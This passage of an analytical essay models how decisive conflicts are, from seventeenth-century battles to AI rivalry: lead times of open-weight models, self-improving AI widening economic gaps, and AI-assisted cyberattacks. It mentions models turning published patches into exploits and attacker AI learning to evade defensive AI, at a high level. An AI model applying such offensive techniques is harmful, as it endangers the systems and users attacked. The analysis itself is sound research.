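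The errors in this example cut the estimate in half, even though they favour neither side. Mistakes in old records have a similar effect, and if they account for half of the variation in the logarithm of the recorded force ratio, the estimate of m will be at most about half its true value.

Historians also see only the battles that took place. In the same example, suppose that the smaller army knows how good its soldiers are but the larger one doesn't, and that each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the prize. The larger side does best to demand everything. An enemy facing four-to-one odds gives in, because it would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win. An enemy that is really an equal match refuses. So every battle is evenly matched, the larger army wins half of them, and the historian concludes that m is zero.

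Real wars are expensive enough to make giving in attractive. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) cites Benmelech and Monteiro's study of 115 conflicts over 75 years. Ten years after a conflict began, the affected countries had lost a cumulative 13% of GDP compared with similar countries at peace, or 20% if the conflict was a civil war.

Commanders also choose their numbers with the outcome in mind, which makes m harder to estimate. A general with bad troops will try to bring more of them. If he brings just enough to offset their poor quality, both sides have an even chance whatever the numbers, and m again appears to be zero.

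Adjustments during the fighting can bias the estimate of m in either direction. Jia and Skaperdas point out that a side close to victory may hold back its reserves, which makes the winner's effort look smaller and lowers the estimate. They also note that a side close to defeat may stop sending troops, which makes the loser's effort look smaller and raises the estimate. They expect these adjustments to matter less in large battles than in small ones.

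Sports offer a cleaner test than wars because researchers can exclude games in which teams had less reason to field their best players or try to win, and it is hard to think of a similar rule for wars. When Jia estimated contest functions from professional basketball, he left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. He also left out games after 31 March, when some teams had already secured a playoff place or had no hope of one.

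Economists usually address this problem with an instrumental variable, something that changes one side's effort but has no other effect on who wins. Researchers on civil war have used rainfall. Rainfall would work badly for battles, because mud slows an attacker whatever the size of its army.

Most of these problems push the estimate down, so the seventeenth-century figure of 0.70 is probably too low. The Second World War figure may be too high, because hindsight pushes estimates up. The real rise in m between the two periods could therefore be much smaller than the estimated rise.

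### National capabilities and military budgets

Political scientists who study whole disputes instead of battles usually measure strength with a capability ratio, which compares national totals such as troops, military spending, population and steel production. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) reports that this ratio predicts how militarised disputes end barely better than random guessing.

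If the capability ratio measured effort correctly, m for such disputes would have to be close to zero. But Carroll and Kenkel used machine learning to build a different measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes about ten times better. Much of the failure therefore comes from how the standard ratio combines its ingredients. A country's steel production, for example, can hardly matter in a border clash that lasts a week. The new measure doesn't provide an estimate of m either, because Carroll and Kenkel designed it to predict results, not to measure what each side put in. Its predictions may also be only modestly good, since the standard ratio improved prediction very little.

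Military budgets are easier to measure, but they are even weaker evidence about m. Skaperdas and Vaidya put world military spending in 2023 at about 2.3% of world GDP. Under the m/(1+m) rule of Hirshleifer's production model, that share would mean an m of about 0.02, so an army twice the size of its enemy would win only 50.3% of the time. That result is implausible, and it is far more likely that the model exaggerates how much is at stake, because most countries don't risk their entire output every year. In the contest for a fixed prize, the same spending fits an m of 1 if the prize gap is worth 9% of GDP a year, and an m of 2 or more if it is worth 4.6%.

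Skaperdas and Vaidya mainly argue that economists neglect these costs. Estimates of the output lost because taxes distort people's choices range from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP, and those for trade barriers from 0.01% to 0.2%. Blomberg and Hess, whom they cite, estimate the average welfare cost of conflict at 8% of consumption, and at around half of consumption in many poor countries.

One of their comparisons is less lopsided. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States between 25% and 40% of one year's GDP. They calculate that this comes to 1.25% to 2% of GDP a year when spread over time at a 5% interest rate. That is no more than the highest estimate for taxes.

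Skaperdas and Vaidya's review contains better evidence on the stakes, G, than on decisiveness, m. Caselli and others found that conflict between two countries is three times as likely when one of them has oil very near the border as when neither has any. Oil makes the territory more valuable without making a small military lead count for more, so this is an effect of G. Skaperdas and Vaidya mostly set m to 1. They explain that modellers usually keep it at or below 1 to ensure that there is an equilibrium in which each side chooses a definite level of effort. This limit is a mathematical convenience, and Hwang's estimate of m for the Second World War is above 3.

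### Were wars more common when attacking was easier?

The claim that an advantage for attackers causes war has rested largely on one case, the First World War, which also inspired much of the theory. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon tried a broader test. Classifying weapons as offensive or defensive and then adding them up is very hard, so he judged each period by its wars. He took long wars with many sieges and small changes of territory as evidence that the defence dominated, and short wars with decisive battles between roughly equal opponents as evidence that the offence did.

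By this standard the defence dominated from 1648 to 1789. Invaders had to take one fortress after another, and Frederick the Great thought the most a prince could hope for was a small border town or some land that wouldn't repay the cost of the campaign. Napoleon's mass armies changed this, and better roads and railways later let large forces move quickly. Fearon compared the two periods using a list of great-power wars compiled by Jack Levy:

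| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between great powers | 20 | 4 |
| Their median length | 6 years | 5 months |
| All wars involving a great power | 32 | 18 |
| Average battle deaths in all these wars | 152,000 | 39,000 |

The great powers fought each other much less often in the later period, when the offence was stronger, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. At the earlier rate, they would have fought about 14 wars instead of 4. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison covers only two periods, and much else changed between them. For example, the settlement of 1815 resolved many old disputes, and wars between great powers had been growing rarer since 1495.

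Fearon also found evidence for the opposite view, that a low λ keeps the peace. The great powers have not fought one another since they acquired nuclear weapons, which make conquest nearly impossible. Distance makes attacking harder too, and 59 of the 67 wars between states since 1815 were between countries that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. But Fearon concedes that neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

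He suggests that a stronger offence might favour peace because it makes war riskier, which widens the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose a state values territory by its square root, which makes it risk-averse, and is equally likely to win or lose everything in a war. It would accept as little as a quarter of the territory to avoid fighting. Now suppose that victory, defeat and a stalemate that leaves it with half are equally likely. It would then insist on at least 32%. Two such states could agree on any division between 25% and 75% if war were all-or-nothing, but only between 32% and 68% if a stalemate were possible.

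The fates of defeated rulers are consistent with this. Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a lost war. From 1815 to 1975, 30% of governments that lost a war fell violently during it or within three years. Among governments that had started the war they lost, the figure was 44%. Leaders also seem to have become more selective about which wars to start. Great powers that started a war won it slightly more than half the time before 1800 and 74% of the time in the nineteenth century.

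Whether any of this is evidence about m depends on what the contest success function describes. If the winner takes everything, two equal states each have an even chance of getting everything or nothing, whatever the value of m. For unequal states, a higher m makes war less of a gamble because the stronger side is more likely to win. On this winner-take-all reading, the change Fearon describes, from fighting over border towns to fighting over the regime's survival, is a rise in G.

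If p is instead each side's final share of territory, a high m means a small lead moves the border a long way. The short, decisive wars of the nineteenth century would then be evidence that m had risen, in line with Hwang's estimates. In that case the great powers fought each other less when m was higher, although most of the models predict that a high m makes peace harder to keep. Risk aversion could explain this if governments couldn't be sure which of them had the small lead that would decide a war.

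Fearon admits that his test can't distinguish these possibilities from an advantage for attackers. A change that made stalemates rarer but helped attackers and defenders equally would still shorten wars, and so look like a shift towards the offence. So scholars who use "offense dominance" to mean a high m can't cite the nineteenth-century peace as proof that a high m is safe, or 1914 as proof that it is dangerous.

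He also warns against confusing the offence-defence balance with one side's head start. Many historians say that tanks gave the offence the advantage in the 1930s. But analysts thought that, even leaving nuclear weapons aside, the defence dominated between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, when both alliances had thousands of tanks. If Germany won in 1940 because it worked out how to use tanks before its enemies did, it had more effective force, which in a contest model is a larger x1 with no change in λ or m.

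## How decisive is AI rivalry, on the evidence so far?

No published study seems to have estimated m for AI rivalry. Hwang could estimate it for seventeenth-century armies because he knew their sizes and who won each battle. For AI rivals, we have benchmark scores and release dates, which show who is ahead but not how much a lead helps a rival win. There is better evidence on how large the leads are, some modelling of how long they might last, and a growing record of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

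### How far ahead are the leaders?

The easiest lead to measure is that of closed models, which companies run on their own servers, over open-weight models, which anyone can download. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

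The lag is smallest when a follower releases a new model, so measuring it then makes followers look closer than they usually are. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since because no better open-weight model has appeared. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95, so the lag at release has shown no steady trend since 2024.

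The measured gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general capability in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that models have seen some of the public questions in training.

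The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report underlying scores of 160 for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, and 171 for the two best closed models. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on the earlier GLM-5.2 and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for previous open-weight models.

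None of these directly measures one state's lead over another. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a Chinese lab can keep its best model private just as an American one can. An open-weight model is also available to everyone, including the rivals of the country that built it.

### What is a three-month lead worth?

A lag in months has to become a lead in effort before a contest model can use it, and that depends on how fast effort is growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If a follower's effort takes the same path three months later, the leader is always 26% ahead. A lag of six and a half months makes it 64%. In the ratio form, the leader's chance of winning is then:

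| m | Three-month lag | Six-and-a-half-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.99 | over 0.99 |

A three-month lag is compatible with anything from nearly even odds to near-certain victory for the leader, depending on m. People cite the short lag as proof either that nobody can dominate, which assumes a low m, or that the race is desperate, which assumes a high one.

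The leader's advantage in effort can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If effort grew tenfold a year instead of 2.5-fold, the same three-month lag would put the leader 78% ahead.

The benchmark scores have to be converted before they can serve as efforts, because the zero point of such an index is a convention. A score of 171 against 160 looks like a lead of 7%. Subtracting 100 from every score would keep all the rankings and gaps the same, but the lead would become 18%, and any estimate of m based on the scores would change with it.

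The history of the lag between closed and open-weight models provides a little evidence. In Hirshleifer's model of anarchy, leads grow from round to round if the decisiveness parameter m is above 1. The lag hasn't grown this way since 2024, so winning one round doesn't seem to have helped the leaders much in the next. However, followers also learn from the leaders' published models, which could offset a strong tendency for leads to grow.

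Cybersecurity may be the best place to estimate m properly. Researchers could have one AI model attack a test network that another defends, repeat this many times, and vary the computing power on each side. They could estimate both m and λ from how often the attacker won. The estimates would apply only to test networks, and a war between nuclear powers could have a completely different m.

### Could automated AI research widen a small lead?

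The main reason to expect a break with the pattern since 2024 is that AI may take over AI research. The country with the best AI would then improve it fastest, so a small lead would grow.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) uses estimates by Eth and Davidson to calculate how fast the technology gap between a leader and its rivals could grow. Eth and Davidson judge that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, and that automating the research could speed this up three- to sixfold. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up and assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading to rivals. The logarithm of the technology gap then grows at a rate of about 0.5 a year.

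At that rate, a 10% lead becomes 17% after one year and 53% after three, and after five years the leader is 3.2 times as far along as its rival. If followers instead close half the gap every five years, one of Sytsma's cases for ordinary technology, the 10% lead shrinks to 5% over the same five years.

This increases the lead and leaves m unchanged, but its effect on who wins is hard to distinguish from that of a higher m. Suppose m is 1 and the contest takes place five years from now. The side with a 10% lead today will by then have odds of 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning. Someone who compared today's lead with the eventual winners would conclude that m was 12.

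Mantell and Stewart describe a test of how close AI is to automating this research, in which Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work. No model reliably met Epoch's standards. The models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which is a large part of research. The test was small, with one attempt per task, and such results go out of date quickly. In another of Epoch's tests, the best models went from struggling to beat a difficult strategy game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty within six months.

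The usual reply is that even very good automated researchers need chips, and that better AI does little for a country until people use it. Sytsma cites build times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Smartphones, which spread quickly, took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption.

This is a good argument against a sudden leap, but the limit on chips doesn't affect everyone equally. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If capability followed computing power, a sevenfold difference would put China more than two years behind at recent growth rates. Its best open-weight model is actually about three months behind. Some of the American computing power serves customers, and several competing labs share it. But the size of the discrepancy suggests that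 extra chips produce a much smaller lead than their number implies, or that followers get much of their progress from the leaders.

### How much would the winner keep?

The prize gap G is larger if an early lead pays off for decades than if rivals catch up in a few years. Sytsma calls the lasting kind of lead a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that the gap between two economies widens by itself faster than the follower can close it. (This is yet another sense of "decisive", and it isn't m.)

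The model has a leader and a follower, and assumes AI that can do any work a human can. It tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also reinforce one another, because developers learn how to improve AI from its use, better AI spreads faster, and a richer economy can buy more hardware.

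Self-improving AI can make the gaps widen without any help from these links. Without it, and with plenty of hardware, they widen if

learning from use × extra use from better AI > fading of the technology gap × fading of the usage gap

In a case that Sytsma calls the "stable gap", the left side is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the leader would pull away. It doesn't, because in this case hardware is scarce and limits how much AI each side can use. The condition for a widening gap is then

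learning from use × reinvestment > fading of the technology gap × (fading of the hardware gap − reinvestment)

Here the left side is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 and the right side is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the lead fades, but slowly. Half of it remains after about 30 years.

Reinvestment corresponds roughly to the share of national income spent on AI hardware. In this example, the gap widens again if reinvestment rises above 6.4%, because the leader's higher income lets it buy hardware faster than the follower can catch up. A hardware shortage therefore holds the leader back when spending is low but protects its lead when spending is very high. Sytsma puts world spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at a few tenths of a percent of world output, far below that threshold.

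Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3 to 24 months, and capital adjusted either slowly or quickly, which accounts for the ranges here:

| Head start | Gap eventually closes | Leader becomes 100 times richer within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
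| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

In the remaining runs the gap was widening slowly. On average the leader was only 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made the final gap larger but had almost no effect on whether it widened.

These percentages are shares of random draws, not forecasts, and they depend heavily on how likely the simulations make self-improving AI. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI. Sytsma drew the rate at which the technology gap feeds on itself evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five runs in eight had self-improving AI from the start. That means around 78% of the runs with it reached a hundredfold gap, and around 5% of the runs without it did. Someone who gave self-improving AI a 10% chance would get an overall figure of about 13%, compared with about half in the simulations.

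Self-improving AI also makes it much harder for the follower to stop the leader from pulling far ahead. Sytsma tested strong measures to restrict the leader's chips, supply chains and use of AI, starting when the leader was already five times richer. The measures prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

Even a hundredfold gap doesn't determine the size of G. The model gives the ratio between the two incomes, so the follower might be poorer than it is today or several times richer. Sytsma notes that economic dominance doesn't by itself allow the leader to coerce anyone. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser from conquest, the loser could be far behind but safe. G would then be very large only for governments that care a lot about their rank.

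### Does AI favour attackers?

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that faster military competition in AI could make war between great powers more likely, depending partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. There is a theoretical argument that it will favour first one and then the other.

Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe base this argument on saturation. On a long front with few troops, reinforcements on both sides help the attacker, who can mass them against a gap in the line. Once defenders are dense everywhere, there are no gaps left. The same can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share p of them. The attacker can use the flaws it has found and the defender has missed, on average 100·p·(1 − p) of them. That number is 9 when each side finds 10% of the flaws and 25 when each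 finds 50%, but it falls back to 9 when each finds 90% and to about 1 when each finds 99%.

Events in 2026 fit the first half of this story. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He added that AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws faster, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched over a thousand in a month. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to level off, but only after a long time.

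The later shift in the defender's favour assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but users still have to install the fix, and the fix itself can show attackers where the flaw was. Lee's *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* describes how GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If only a share u of fixes arrives in time, the attacker can use 100·p·(1 − u·p) flaws. With u = 0.6 and both sides finding 90%, that is 41 flaws, compared with 9 if every fix arrives in time. If fewer than half of the fixes arrive in time, more investment on both sides always helps the attacker.

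#### Bono's contest

A newer model reaches almost the opposite conclusion about timing. In Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, an attacker invests a in AI and a defender invests d. With a factor for the quality of the defender's threat signals set to 1, the attacker's odds of a breach are

[q0/(1 − q0)] · h(a) / (1 + e(a)·d)

where q0 is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI. The attacker's AI does two things. It makes attacks stronger, so h rises with a, and it learns to get around the defender's AI, so e, the effectiveness of each unit of defence, falls. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

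Bono's "arms race ratio", R, is the effect of one more unit of attack on the chance of a breach, divided by the effect of one more unit of defence:

R = h′·(1 + e·d)/(h·e) + |e′|·d/e

Here h′ and e′ are the rates at which h and e change as the attacker invests more. When R is below 1, the next unit helps the defender more than the attacker. The second term is zero if the defender has no AI and grows as the defender adds more, because the attacker then has more defence to undermine.

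Bono leaves h and e general. As an example, let h be √(1 + a) and e be 1/(1 + a), with a 20% chance of a breach at the start. R then works out at 0.5 + 1.5·d/(1 + a):

| Attacker invests | Defender invests | Chance of a breach | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.28 | 1.8 |

At first a unit of defence is worth two units of attack. If both sides invest equally, the defender gains slightly until each has invested 0.5, and after that the attacker gains. A defender that invests 3 while the attacker has no AI cuts the risk to 6%, but this also makes the attacker's first unit five times as effective as the defender's next unit.

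Garfinkel and Dafoe expect attackers to gain first and defenders later, while in this example defenders gain first. The difference depends on whether attackers run out of things to attack. A fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws, but Bono's attacker targets whatever defences exist, so it always has something to attack. Companies keep releasing new software, much of it written with AI, so I wouldn't count on the flaws running out soon, though AI could also check new code before release.

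Neither model is about m. R measures which side gains more from its next unit of investment, so it most resembles an attacker's multiplier (λ) that changes as both sides invest.

Bono thinks defenders' best hope is to share information. Suppose a defender with 3 units has to divide them among ten systems that learn nothing from each other, and the attacker puts 3 units into one of them. The chance of a breach is 0.32, nearly as high as with no AI defence. If an attack on one system immediately improves detection on the others, the number of systems stops mattering. Detecting large campaigns also requires signals from other organisations, but each organisation would rather spend on protecting itself. Bono argues that defenders will therefore spend too much on private defence and too little on sharing, but doesn't prove this for a model with many defenders.

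#### What the attacks look like

The NCSC's post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, is the most useful official account so far. Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made attackers faster and more persistent and let them attack more targets. It also cut their costs, largely because they could combine ready-made hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But the weaknesses they exploited were all familiar, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

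In Bono's model, this is mostly a fall in the cost of attacking. A lower cost leads to more attacks, even if each unit of attack is no more effective than before, so a rise in the number of attacks is not evidence of a rise in λ. To tell whether λ has risen, we would need to know what share of attacks succeeds against defenders of a given strength, which the NCSC's account doesn't include.

The NCSC does agree with Bono that defenders are at a disadvantage in using AI. Its *One does not simply defend agentically*, from September, warns that defenders can't use AI the same way attackers do. Bono's explanation is that an attacker can try anything, while a defender who finds a flaw has to fix it without breaking a system that people depend on.

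The attacks are also very weak evidence about m. Many attackers got in using open models that were months behind the best closed ones, which defenders could buy. That would be surprising if a small lead in AI decided such contests. But the victims were often organisations that had neglected basic security, and they may not have been using the better models.

The NCSC's tone changed a week later. Its 1 December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, followed news that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that this test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The two NCSC posts don't conflict, because the November one was about what ordinary attackers were doing. But if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, ordinary attackers could have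 the same capability between April and July 2027.
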